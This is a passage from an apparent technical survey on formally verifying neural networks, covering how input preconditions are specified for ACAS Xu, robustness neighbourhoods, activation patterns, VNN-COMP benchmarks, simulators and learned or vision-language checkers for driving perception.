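A system could also ignore brief failures. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 1.6 years of continuous operation at 20 inputs a second. But independence is a poor assumption for video. The system would also be using unproved outputs until the third failure, so someone would have to prove that the rest of the system can tolerate two bad outputs in a row, much as Yang and Ozay proved that theirs could tolerate missing measurements.

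Bansal and colleagues reduce this drawback in another way. When the car's machine-learning component proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends back the violated constraint and requests a new proposal. It imposes its own safe action only if the new proposal also fails the check.

### Objections to the premises

Premise 1 presupposes a Q, and one can object that the missing postcondition is the deeper gap. Requirements engineers often write

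D, S ⊨ R

which means that the assumptions about the domain, D, and the specification of the machine, S, together ensure the requirement, R. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, note that for a learned component S is often incomplete, because its behaviour comes from data. A team that cannot define "detects the pedestrian" has nothing to prove, and the precondition for it has no definition either.

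Q has to come first, as the objection says, but a good Q does not make P unnecessary. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived their Q from the needs of the controller, and they still could not prove which pictures would lead the network to satisfy it. In Bennaceur and colleagues' example of a braking system, the safety goal depends on the assumption that the crossing is visible. When they varied the scene in a simulator, the car failed to brake properly in some cases with small children or bad weather. They took failures in extreme fog as a sign that nobody had set the limits of the domain clearly enough.

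Some properties hold for every input. If the last step of a steering network limits the angle to 30 degrees either way, the precondition P is "true" and needs no check. Such properties tend to be weak, because an angle within the limit can still steer the car into a ditch.

Premise 2 is a matter of logic, and it holds even if a network's behaviour rarely changes abruptly at the edge of P. Without a known limit on how fast the output changes, an input's closeness to P proves nothing about the output. The one-number network from earlier has such a limit. Its output is at most 7 for x between 0 and 3 and rises by no more than 2 for each unit of x, so at x = 3.1 it is at most 7.2. This is a new proof, with a larger P and a looser Q.

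Critics of premise 3 can point out that ordinary software also depends on unstated preconditions. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls a 1995 report by a team that had tried to build a system from reusable components. The components' developers had documented them in good faith, but several components were each built to control the program's main loop. Shaw also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which in July 2024 sent out a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had validated its code months earlier and, in Shaw's paraphrase of its first analysis, had released only data.

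These cases show that the problem is older than neural networks, but both are failures of the kind the argument predicts. A programmer can also often work out a missing precondition by reading the code that handles the input, but can hardly do so by reading the weights of a large network. Shaw recommends "sufficient correctness", where the confidence required depends on the consequences of failure and on how likely a person is to notice a problem and step in. By that standard, the argument matters most for components whose errors can kill and that nobody supervises closely.

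Another objection to premise 3 is that the output alone is sometimes enough to confirm the postcondition Q. If Q is f ≥ 2, the engineer can run the network and compare the result with 2. She then accepts exactly the inputs in the exact precondition without computing it, so the premise is too strong for postconditions of this sort. But she learns that an output is bad only after the network produces it, so she does not know in advance when the backup will have to take over. Many postconditions also depend on more than the output. For example, the network can give the estimate "centred and straight" whether it is true or false, so she cannot confirm it from the output alone.

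Premise 4 ties trust to evidence that Q holds in use. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety belongs to the whole system, including the people and organisations in it, and that accidents can happen when no component has failed. A checked precondition can therefore support trust in a component's output without establishing that the car or aircraft is safe. Even for this limited support, the proof needs a P that someone can check.

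Correlated errors weaken the case for using redundancy instead of guarantees for individual components. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent, but one in 2,000 if the second missed half of the pedestrians that the first missed. Bansal and colleagues say that such correlated faults are common in learned components, which they give as a reason to use backups with different algorithms or sensors.

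A backup of that kind needs a guarantee of its own. In Perception Simplex, a conventional algorithm searches for obstacles in LiDAR data, which are distance measurements made with laser light. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, it would be certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. The car cannot measure an obstacle that it has not yet detected, so it cannot check this condition directly. The designers instead derive a maximum safe speed from it, and the car can check its own speed. Bansal and colleagues also state, as an assumption of their safety theorem, that the safety layer operates within its limits of validity. The redundant design thus still relies on a precondition, but for a simpler component,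 where engineers can write one.

Some designs reduce how much must be proved about the backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with run-time checks, so even the backup can be a neural network. The guarantee then depends on those checks. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from the assumptions about its environment stated in its contract.

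The remaining objection is that a strict precondition can make a system unusable, as the table shows. A small sufficient precondition makes this worse because it also rejects good inputs. An operator may reasonably decide that a car which keeps stopping is more dangerous than one that sometimes acts on an unproved output. But removing the check does not extend the proof to inputs outside P. If 99.9% of inputs meet P, the network still receives one that doesn't every 50 seconds on average, and without the check the system does not detect it. The engineers can try to prove Q on a larger region, accept a weaker Q, or find a gentler fallback than a full stop. If they let the network act outside P, they need other evidence for those inputs.

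## Input conditions in verified safety and robustness properties

A few networks have written preconditions. The best-known belong to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose "weak left" region Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checks ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks with a verifier of the same name and gives the exact input limits for each one.

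### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, designed for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory for the table, so engineers trained neural networks to replace it that need less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

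Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3.

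According to the fifth property, the network advises "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The precondition puts this into numbers:

| Input | Limits in the precondition | In other units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 250 to 400 feet | 76 to 122 metres |
| Direction of the intruder | 0.2 to 0.4 radians | 11 to 23 degrees left of straight ahead |
| Intruder's relative heading | −3.141592 to −3.136592 radians | within 0.3 degrees of exactly opposite |
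| Own speed | 100 to 400 feet per second | 110 to 439 km/h |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 400 feet per second | 0 to 439 km/h |

The postcondition is that "strong right" has the lowest score. The region is a box, so a program can check whether an input lies inside it with ten comparisons. Katz and colleagues proved the property for the one network it applies to.

The property's description in words covers many more encounters than its numerical bounds do. The bounds exclude an intruder 45 degrees to the left, as well as one whose course is one degree off the exact opposite of the aircraft's own. Anyone who reads only the description will expect a guarantee in encounters that the proof does not cover.

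The third property has similar limits. If the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Its precondition is

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction between −0.06 and 0.06 radians
- relative heading at least 3.10 radians
- own speed at least 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed at least 960 feet per second

Katz and colleagues proved this for 42 networks. But the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet a second, so they are less than a second from passing or colliding. A useful warning would have to come much earlier, at a distance the proof does not cover.

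The seventh property, that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, has a far larger precondition. It allows any direction and heading, distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The third property's input box covers about one part in 40 million of that region. The verifier timed out on the seventh property, which Katz and colleagues attribute to the large input region and the particular network.

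People could write these preconditions because there are only five inputs, each in a known unit, so an expert can decide how many feet count as "near". The lookup table helped with the postconditions because it gives an answer for each situation independently of the network. The eighth property, for instance, requires that after a "weak left" advisory, when the vertical separation is large, the network either repeats the advisory or gives the all-clear. The verifier found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the table, and Katz and colleagues marked the mistake for correction by retraining.

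The properties can also be wrong. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the failures were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Proving all ten properties would also not prove that the aircraft will not collide. That would require combining them with an analysis of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

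### Neighbourhoods of known inputs

Nobody can write limits like these for a photograph, pixel by pixel, because the brightness of one pixel means little by itself. Researchers who verify image networks usually start from a picture and ask whether small changes to it can alter the decision. Let x₀ be the picture and ε the largest change allowed in any pixel. The network is locally robust at x₀ if, for every x,

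‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x₀)

The left side is the precondition. The symbol ‖ ‖∞ is the largest difference in any single input, so the region is a box centred at x₀ with sides of length 2ε. A short script can produce such a box from any picture, even if whoever writes it doesn't know what the pixels show.

An attacker can take a picture that the network classifies correctly, change it slightly and get a different label. A proof of local robustness rules this out for one picture and for changes up to a set size.

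The maximum ε varies from point to point. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one of the ACAS Xu networks. At three, no change of up to 0.1 in each input altered the advisory. At another, the verifier found an altered advisory within 0.05 but proved there was none within 0.025.

Training a network for a larger ε also lowers its accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε set to 2 of 255 brightness levels, one network labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that the correct label was stable for 66.0%. With ε set to 8 levels, the figures for a network of the same type were 57.2% and 35.5%.

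Each of these preconditions covers the inputs near an image already collected. If a new image is far from all the collected images, no proof applies to it, even if it looks ordinary.

The reference label causes a separate problem. The formula compares the network's answer near x₀ with its answer at x₀, so it can hold even when the network misclassifies x₀. A verifier's user can require the label from the data set instead, but if that label is wrong, a network can pass only by repeating the mistake. As an example of such a mistake, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, show an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that is labelled 7 but that their method classifies as a 1.

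An engineer could avoid relying on old pictures by running the verifier on each new picture as it arrives, with that picture as x₀. This would prove that the decision is stable, though not that it is right. It would also be too slow for a moving car, since verifiers in the 2026 competition were allowed up to 100 seconds per picture in several image benchmarks.

### How little the neighbourhoods cover

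Geng and colleagues call the usual practice "data as specification" and argue that it covers too little. In one of their examples, the closest training image to a test image of a 1 is 0.53 away, so at least one pixel differs by 135 of 255 grey levels. Yet a change of only 0.2 to that training image can make the network classify it as an 8. Any neighbourhood of the training image in which the network is always correct must therefore have a radius smaller than 0.2, so it can't include the test image.

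They also measured the distance between all pairs of MNIST images that show the same digit. For every digit, even the closest pair was much farther apart than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 competition. They report that neighbourhoods of the training images cover 0% of the test images.

The choice of distance explains part of this gap. If a pen stroke moves by one pixel, a black pixel can turn white, and the distance rises to 1 although the digit looks much the same. But Geng and colleagues also found large gaps with the straight-line distance, which takes all pixels into account.

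Their criticism applies to neighbourhoods used as preconditions for everyday operation. A small neighbourhood may still be what the engineer needs against an attacker who starts from a known image.

### Conditions on hidden neurons

Geng and colleagues look for a better precondition inside the network. They call a ReLU neuron active if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. An activation pattern requires some neurons to be active and some to be inactive, and allows the rest to be either.

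To find a pattern for a digit, they run all its training images through the network and count how often each neuron is active. They then choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99. A neuron joins the active list if at least 99% of the images activate it, and the inactive list if at most 1% do. Lowering δ adds neurons to the lists, so fewer inputs follow the pattern. The results for the digit 1 show the trade-off:

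| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With δ at 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that every input following this pattern gets the label 1, however far it is from any training image. The pattern is thus a sufficient precondition for "the output is 1". It covers 84% of unseen images of that digit, while neighbourhoods covered none. Across all ten digits, the patterns at this threshold cover 78% of the test images, with the lowest share, 71%, for the digit 8.

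Geng and colleagues write that the pattern serves, to some extent, as a reasonable, machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. That claim goes beyond the proof, which concerns only the network's label. The proof covers every possible input, including meaningless images, which the network also labels as 1 if they follow the pattern. The evidence that real inputs with this pattern are 1s is statistical and comes from 8,865 test images of other digits, none of which followed it.

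The method did less well on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where no usable pattern existed at δ = 1. With δ lowered to 0.9 and neighbourhoods ten times as wide as the usual limit, the verifier succeeded for three of seven photographs, and it checked each against only one wrong label.

Prophecy, an earlier method that Gopinath, Converse and colleagues presented in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also uses hidden neurons. As Geng and colleagues describe it, the method records the activations in one layer and uses them to train a decision tree. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions on neurons that leads to a predicted output. A class can have several paths, and training selects the neurons that best separate the outputs. Geng and colleagues instead want a single dominant pattern per class, which they find by counting. The pattern should cover many normal inputs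 and exclude adversarial ones. Both methods derive the list of neurons from examples, and it becomes a guarantee only when a verifier has proved it.

An activation pattern is easy for a program to check, because the network already computes all the activations when it makes a prediction, but much harder for an engineer to understand. In the two-input network from earlier, the neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is inactive exactly when x₁ ≤ x₂, which is easy to understand. In a network for MNIST, a first-layer neuron is active when a weighted sum of 784 brightness values is positive, and the later neurons depend on the earlier ones. One network that Geng and colleagues used has six layers of 256 neurons.

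This limits the pattern's use in a larger system. A run-time monitor can use the pattern to reject individual inputs, but it is of little use in a contract between components. A camera supplier could promise a minimum brightness but cannot promise that neuron 137 will be inactive. Retraining the network changes what its neurons respond to, so the engineers then have to find and prove a new pattern. The pattern also cannot serve as the required precondition, because it comes from the network that the engineers want to test.

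### What verifiers work on today

Neighbourhoods remain the most common precondition in published benchmarks. The main contest for verifiers, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. In 2025 it had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 in an extended track for less popular problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 it had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. Each instance in these benchmarks consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit.

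The organisers do not sort the benchmarks by type of precondition, but a count from their descriptions of the 2026 regular track gives the following picture:

| Input region | Benchmarks | Instances | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings of a reference input | 12 | 2,296 | 68% |
| Ranges taken from the problem itself | 6 | 553 | 16% |
| Both kinds | 2 | 182 | 5% |
| Artificial problems for testing verifiers | 3 | 192 | 6% |
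| No description available | 1 | 150 | 4% |

The safeNLP benchmark accounts for almost half of the instances in the first row. Its networks classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The precondition is the smallest box that contains the numerical codes of a sentence and its rewordings. This box has no fixed ε, but it surrounds a known example. Without safeNLP, the share of instances whose precondition surrounds a known example drops to 53%.

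Other neighbourhoods in the first row are very small. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may move by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Five of the six benchmarks with ranges taken from the problem use networks with at most six inputs. One is ACAS Xu, and another is cersyve, whose safety properties must hold throughout a bounded space of positions, speeds and similar quantities. Two of the five put an image generator in front of the network, so the inputs become quantities such as an aircraft's position.

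Engineers can also write input conditions for networks with many inputs. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 sensor values. Some of their properties concern neighbourhoods, but others have an "if-then" form, with given ranges for the inputs and an expected range for the result. Engineers can write such rules because they know what the sensors measure.

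The winning verifier in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. This fits the view, which Albarghouthi shares, that specification is now harder than verification. But it is weak evidence, because the contestants voted on which benchmarks to include and some proposers chose time limits and problem sizes to suit the tools. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, is also consistent with that view, because its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and nobody has shown a comparable shortcut for deciding which inputs a network must handle.

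### Languages for writing the conditions

Contestants receive their preconditions in a format called VNN-LIB, in a text file that accompanies the network. The file describes a counterexample, so it contains the precondition and the opposite of the postcondition. For the one-number network max(0, 2x + 1), with x between 0 and 3 and an output of at most 7, the central lines would be

    (assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
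    (assert (<= X[0] 3.0))
    (assert (> Y[0] 7.0))

If no input satisfies all three lines, the property holds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists having to negate the postcondition by hand as one of the format's drawbacks. A mistake in the precondition can be worse. If someone swaps the 0 and the 3, no number satisfies the first two lines, so the precondition is empty and the verifier reports that the property holds.

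The first version of the VNN-LIB format had no precise grammar or mathematical meaning, and different verifiers accepted different variants of it. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies a precise grammar and a mathematical meaning. Every regular benchmark in the 2026 competition came with a version in the new format.

Version 2.0 also adds preconditions on hidden neurons, which activation patterns require. A file can now refer to two copies of a network, which makes it possible to state global robustness, the property that if any two inputs differ by at most δ, their outputs differ by at most ε. Global robustness needs no reference picture, but it is much harder to prove, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

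Rounding is a further difficulty, because networks run with rounded numbers while many verifiers model them with exact arithmetic. In the new format, authors must declare the type "real" if they accept a proof about the exact version, even though it may not hold for the network as it runs. The 2026 organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples, which must now satisfy the precondition exactly. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the precondition, which in effect enlarged it, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it and both counted as correct.

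VNN-LIB 2.0 types specify number formats but not units, so a file can limit an input to between 250 and 400 without showing that the values are in feet. Vehicle and CAISAR are higher-level languages in which users can write "for every input" directly, and the software translates the property into queries for a verifier. This removes some opportunities for mistakes, but the user still has to know which inputs the property should cover.

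## Conditions on images and scenes

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which take five measured inputs, a driving network takes the pixel values of a camera image. Its designers may want a precondition on the scene, such as "a road in daylight with an unobstructed view", but nobody knows a formula over pixel values that identifies such scenes.

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) explain in *CAMUS* why such a formula is unlikely to be found. Any grid of colour values is technically an image, but few of these grids make sense, and nobody can specify which ones do. A formula that could find every pedestrian in an image without error would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

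Some parts of a scene condition can be translated into conditions on pixel values. For example, a program can compute the average brightness of an image. But even "daylight" can't be defined by a brightness limit alone, because a tunnel wall in the headlights can be as bright as a road at noon.

### Why boxes over pixels fail

Suppose a picture of 28 by 28 pixels shows a black vertical stroke on white, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, where white is 0 and black is 1. Suppose also that the precondition allows a stroke of this size in any column, at the same height. Moving the stroke one column to the right changes 40 pixels from one extreme to the other. A neighbourhood of the original picture in which each pixel can change by at most ε includes the shifted stroke only if ε is at least 1, and then it includes every possible picture.

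A box with separate limits for each pixel is only a little better. To include both strokes, it has to let the 40 pixels vary freely while the other 744 stay white. It then contains 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) pictures in pure black and white, and two of them show the stroke. The rest are a blank page and dot patterns. A box that covers all 28 columns has to let 560 pixels vary. It contains a 169-digit number of black-and-white pictures, of which 28 meet the condition.

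A verifier has to prove the postcondition for every input that the precondition allows. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) used the verifier Marabou to check whether networks for handwritten digits are always confident in their answers, allowing every possible pixel value. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked like a digit from the data set. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with road images. The verifier always found counterexamples, but experts rejected them as too far from anything a camera would record. Such a counterexample shows that the property does not hold for all allowed inputs, but it is not evidence that the network would fail on a road.

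Seshia and colleagues suggest measuring similarity between scenes rather than pixels. They write R for a "rendering" function that turns a scene description s, which lists the objects and their properties, into an image R(s). The network f is semantically robust if, for all scenes s and s′,

s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

The stroke and its shifted copy are close by this measure, although 40 of their pixels differ completely. To use the definition, engineers need either a working R or a way to recover the scene from an image.

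### Simulators and generators

Carmakers already use simulators to produce training images, so Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to use one as R. Their simulator g takes parameters s, such as the weather and the positions of the pedestrians, and returns an image. The property to prove is

for all s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

where S is the set of allowed parameters and Φ is the requirement. In the stroke example, s is the column number and S contains the numbers from 1 to 28, so the precondition covers exactly the 28 intended pictures. The requirement Φ can also refer to s, which lists the pedestrians, so a proof can establish that the network finds them correctly.

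Girard-Satabin and colleagues also suggest splitting the network into a perception part p, which recovers the parameters from the image, and a reasoning part that decides what to do. The requirement on perception is that the recovered parameters are nearly right:

for all s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

Engineers would prove this once and repeat only the proof about the reasoning part when, for example, the car moves to a country with different traffic rules.

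The paper's trial problem uses small black-and-white images in which each white pixel is an obstacle. The network should advise a change of direction exactly when an obstacle lies in the bottom half. Even at 9 by 9 pixels there are 2⁸¹ possible images, about 2.4 trillion trillion, which is too many to test. The abstract announces a proof, but the paper leaves the experimental results for a later version. The problem avoids the main difficulty, because every black-and-white image is a valid scene and "at least one white pixel in the bottom half" is already a formula over pixels. The accompanying software can translate networks into logic but can't yet translate simulators.

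A finished proof of this kind would cover only images that the simulator can produce. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require those images to be realistic and varied, but they have no proof that a simulator meets either requirement. The condition is also hard to check on the road, where the car has the image but not the parameters s. A clock and a rain sensor could supply some of them, but pedestrians' positions would have to come from a perception system, which is the component under test.

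A generative model replaces the hand-written simulator with a network G, trained on photographs, that turns a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, into an image. The property becomes that Q(f(G(z))) holds for all z in a box. If G is good, it turns the values in the box into plausible images instead of noise. A verifier can treat G as extra layers in front of f, as in the two competition benchmarks with image generators.

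However, G can produce very few of the possible images. If z consists of two numbers, these images form at most a two-dimensional surface, which has no volume in a space with 784 dimensions. A real photograph with a little sensor noise almost certainly lies off the surface, so the proof does not apply to it. Engineers could extend the proof to all images within some distance of the surface, but verification would be harder, and checking an incoming image would require searching for a suitable z. G may also be unable to produce scenes that were rare in the training photographs.

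An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, avoids the search. Xie and colleagues count an image as plausible if the autoencoder reproduces it closely. With this condition added, the counterexamples to their confidence property looked much more like digits than like noise, although the verifier still found one for every network. The condition works only as well as the autoencoder recognises unfamiliar inputs.

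### Checkers learned from examples

Xie and colleagues' main proposal is to train a second network, which they call a specification network, to decide whether an image meets the condition. Suppose f controls a car and has to slow down for stop signs. They train a detector g that answers "yes" if it finds a stop sign, and then try to prove

{g(x) = yes} y ← f(x) {y = decelerate}

The verifier combines the constraints for both networks and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything other than "slow down".

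Xie and colleagues tried a simpler version on ten classes of German traffic signs, using images of 16 by 16 pixels. The classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification networks had three layers of five. The verifier proved that whenever a specification network detected its class of sign, the classifier gave the same answer. For handwritten digits, every run that finished produced a counterexample. They believe the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the difference.

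The proof would also succeed if the specification network never output "yes", because no image would then satisfy the precondition. Someone therefore has to measure how many real signs that network detects. A counterexample could be due to a fault in either network.

Cheng and colleagues build the checker into the network under test, which makes larger networks manageable. They examined a network from Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. People labelled images according to whether the road bent to the right. The checker, a small classifier, then learned to predict this label from the neurons in one of the network's last layers. The verifier ignores the earlier layers and checks whether any combination of values in that layer makes the classifier output "bends right" while the network steers far left. Every image produces some combination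 of values in that layer, so if no combination has this effect, no image can.

If the neurons could take any value, this search would again include combinations that no road image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited each neuron to the range of values it took on the training images, and sometimes also limited the differences between the values of neighbouring neurons. These limits become part of the precondition, so a run-time monitor has to check them in the car.

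Under these limits, they proved that when the classifier detects a right-hand bend, the network never steers far left, but they could not prove that it never steers straight ahead. For some conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the classifier was barely more accurate than chance. They suspect that the last layers keep only what the network needs for its output, so information about other cars may be gone by then.

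The classifier can also miss a bend, so Cheng and colleagues claim the property only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images that show a right-hand bend the classifier misses. This probability can be misleading when the condition is rare. If 10% of the images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses one bend in 20, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%. If only 1% of the images show a bend and the classifier misses half of them, the guarantee is still 99.5%, but the proof leaves out half of the bends.

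### What people can still recognise

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, take the condition from human eyesight. If a change to an image does not stop people from recognising the object, it should not stop the network either. They measure the size of the change as

Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF is an existing score of visual quality that equals 1 when the changed image is as good as the original. They set Δ to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image.

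About 2,000 people looked at each picture for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. The researchers had altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness. For each kind of change, they looked for the amount of change, Δ, at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost it was 0.84, so a network meets the requirement if its accuracy on frosted pictures with Δ up to 0.84 is no lower than on the originals.

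None of 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, but failing did not always mean that a classifier performed poorly. ResNet50 recognised cars with 99.5% accuracy on the original pictures and 99.1% on pictures with added noise. Given the spread in the measurements, it would have needed to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy pictures than on the originals to pass, which is impossible when starting from 99.5%. Other networks had a clearer problem. The accuracy of one that worked with smaller pictures fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

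This condition does not depend on any trained network, so it can be required as a precondition. It cannot be used as a run-time check, because computing Δ takes both the altered picture and the clean original, and a car driving in frost has only the altered one. The limits also apply only to the task and the kind of picture used in the experiment. For example, the limit for frost was 0.61 for the smaller pictures instead of 0.84. Hu and colleagues also test networks on samples of altered pictures, so passing their tests would not prove that a network is reliable.

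### Scene concepts from vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images and their captions, so engineers can use it to check images for a condition they have written in words. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues use CLIP for this in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024). CLIP turns an image or a caption into a vector of 512 numbers, and the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. To measure how strongly an image shows "wheels", the researchers average the vectors for several captions that mention wheels and compare the direction of that average with the direction of the image's vector.

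An engineer can use these strengths to write a precondition such as "wheels and metal, but no ears", and require the classifier to answer "truck" or "car" when an image meets it. Most of the published checks instead start from the classifier's answer and place a condition on the image. For example, if the classifier answers "truck", the image must show wheels more strongly than ears.

CLIP is too large to include in the proof, so the researchers fitted a linear map from the last hidden layer of their classifier to the 512 numbers CLIP outputs. This left only the classifier's final layer to verify, and each check took a few seconds at most. They also checked whether the concept strengths on test pictures matched common sense. For trucks, relevant concepts such as wheels were usually stronger than irrelevant ones such as wings, except in comparisons that involved the concept "text".

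However, the map loses information. In one case the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane directly from the picture, but the classifier's hidden values, once mapped into CLIP's numbers, also came out as a ship, so the concept reading did not reveal the mistake. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the way they measure concepts.

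More recent work gives vision-language models a larger role. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes SemaLens, a tool that would use them to measure which scene features a set of test images covers, and to explain and monitor perception networks. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) ask the models which conditions an image shows. They collected ten pictures for each of 232 conditions, from road markings to weather, and tested four models without training them for the task. The best results came from splitting the question among five specialised prompts, such as one for signs and one for weather, with definitions and instructions to reason step by step.

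Ünal and colleagues measured only recall on this collection, which is the share of pictures in which the model named the condition that the picture was chosen to show. Recall captures the dangerous error for a hazard such as fog, which is to overlook it. For something the driving network needs, such as visible lane markings, the dangerous error is to report it when it is absent, which recall does not measure. They also chose pictures that show each condition unambiguously, mostly in daytime, although a car needs the check most in borderline cases, such as markings that are half worn away.

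### The checker's own precondition

The stop-sign detector g works on some images and fails on others, and nobody has specified which images those are. Specification networks, hidden-layer classifiers and vision-language models can all check an incoming image, but they also learn from examples, so they have the same problem. Each learned checker would need another checker to tell us when to trust it, and so on without end.

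One kind of guarantee is still possible despite this regress. If the precondition is "g answers yes" and the postcondition is "f slows down", the proof covers every image on which g answers "yes", whether or not it shows a stop sign, and the car can check the precondition by running g. It would be a mistake to read "g answers yes" as "there is a stop sign ahead", because the proof does not show that g is correct.

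One reply is that the checker can be simpler than the network it checks. Xie and colleagues' traffic-sign detectors had 15 hidden neurons, and their classifiers had 36. Small networks are easier to verify, but the behaviour of 15 neurons that read 256 pixels is still hard to describe in words. A simpler checker ends the regress only if it does not have to be learned. For example, a clock and a light sensor can determine whether it is daylight, and the sensor's manufacturer can state its limits. No comparably simple instrument can recognise a pedestrian who is about to step into the road.

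Another reply is to train the checker independently. Xie and colleagues recommend different training data and preferably a different architecture, and they suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks. This reduces the risk that both networks learn the same mistake from the same faulty data, although both may still misread a sign covered in snow. Cheng and colleagues' classifier cannot be independent because its input comes from the neurons of the network under test. If the earlier layers have not preserved information about a bend in the road, the classifier cannot detect the bend.

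The most useful reply is that engineers can test the checker separately. If they have proved that f slows down whenever g detects a stop sign, then f can fail to slow down only at signs that g misses. Therefore

Pr(f fails to slow down at a stop sign) ≤ Pr(g misses a stop sign)

If tests show that g misses one sign in 1,000, f fails on at most one in 1,000. This bound holds even if the two networks make the same mistakes. But the engineers could have tested f directly on the same signs, so the proof adds little for a single network. It becomes worthwhile when many manufacturers use g as a reference, or when f changes often, because the engineers can then redo the proof after each retraining instead of repeating the tests.

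In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) argue for separate tests of vision-language models. Developers sometimes use one such model to judge another's answers, but the judge can also report objects that are not there or miss real ones. They call this the "recursive problem of hallucinations". To avoid it, they compare the models' answers with human labels for 1,000 street images before anyone installs a model in a car. They report perfect agreement between their two annotators, but each annotator labelled half of the images and then checked the other's labels. This is a weaker test of agreement than having both annotators label every image.

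A thousand images are also few for a safety-critical checker. Even if a model made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, that would be one error every 17 seconds on average. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need to run the model on about three million labelled images without it making an error.

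Any such figure has its own precondition, because it applies only to images like those tested. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues used daytime images from a car's front camera in Boston. A clock and a map are enough to check "daytime in Boston", so the regress of preconditions can stop there. But this condition is much coarser than "an unobstructed view", because a car with mud on its camera lens would still meet it.

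## Sufficient preconditions computed with proof

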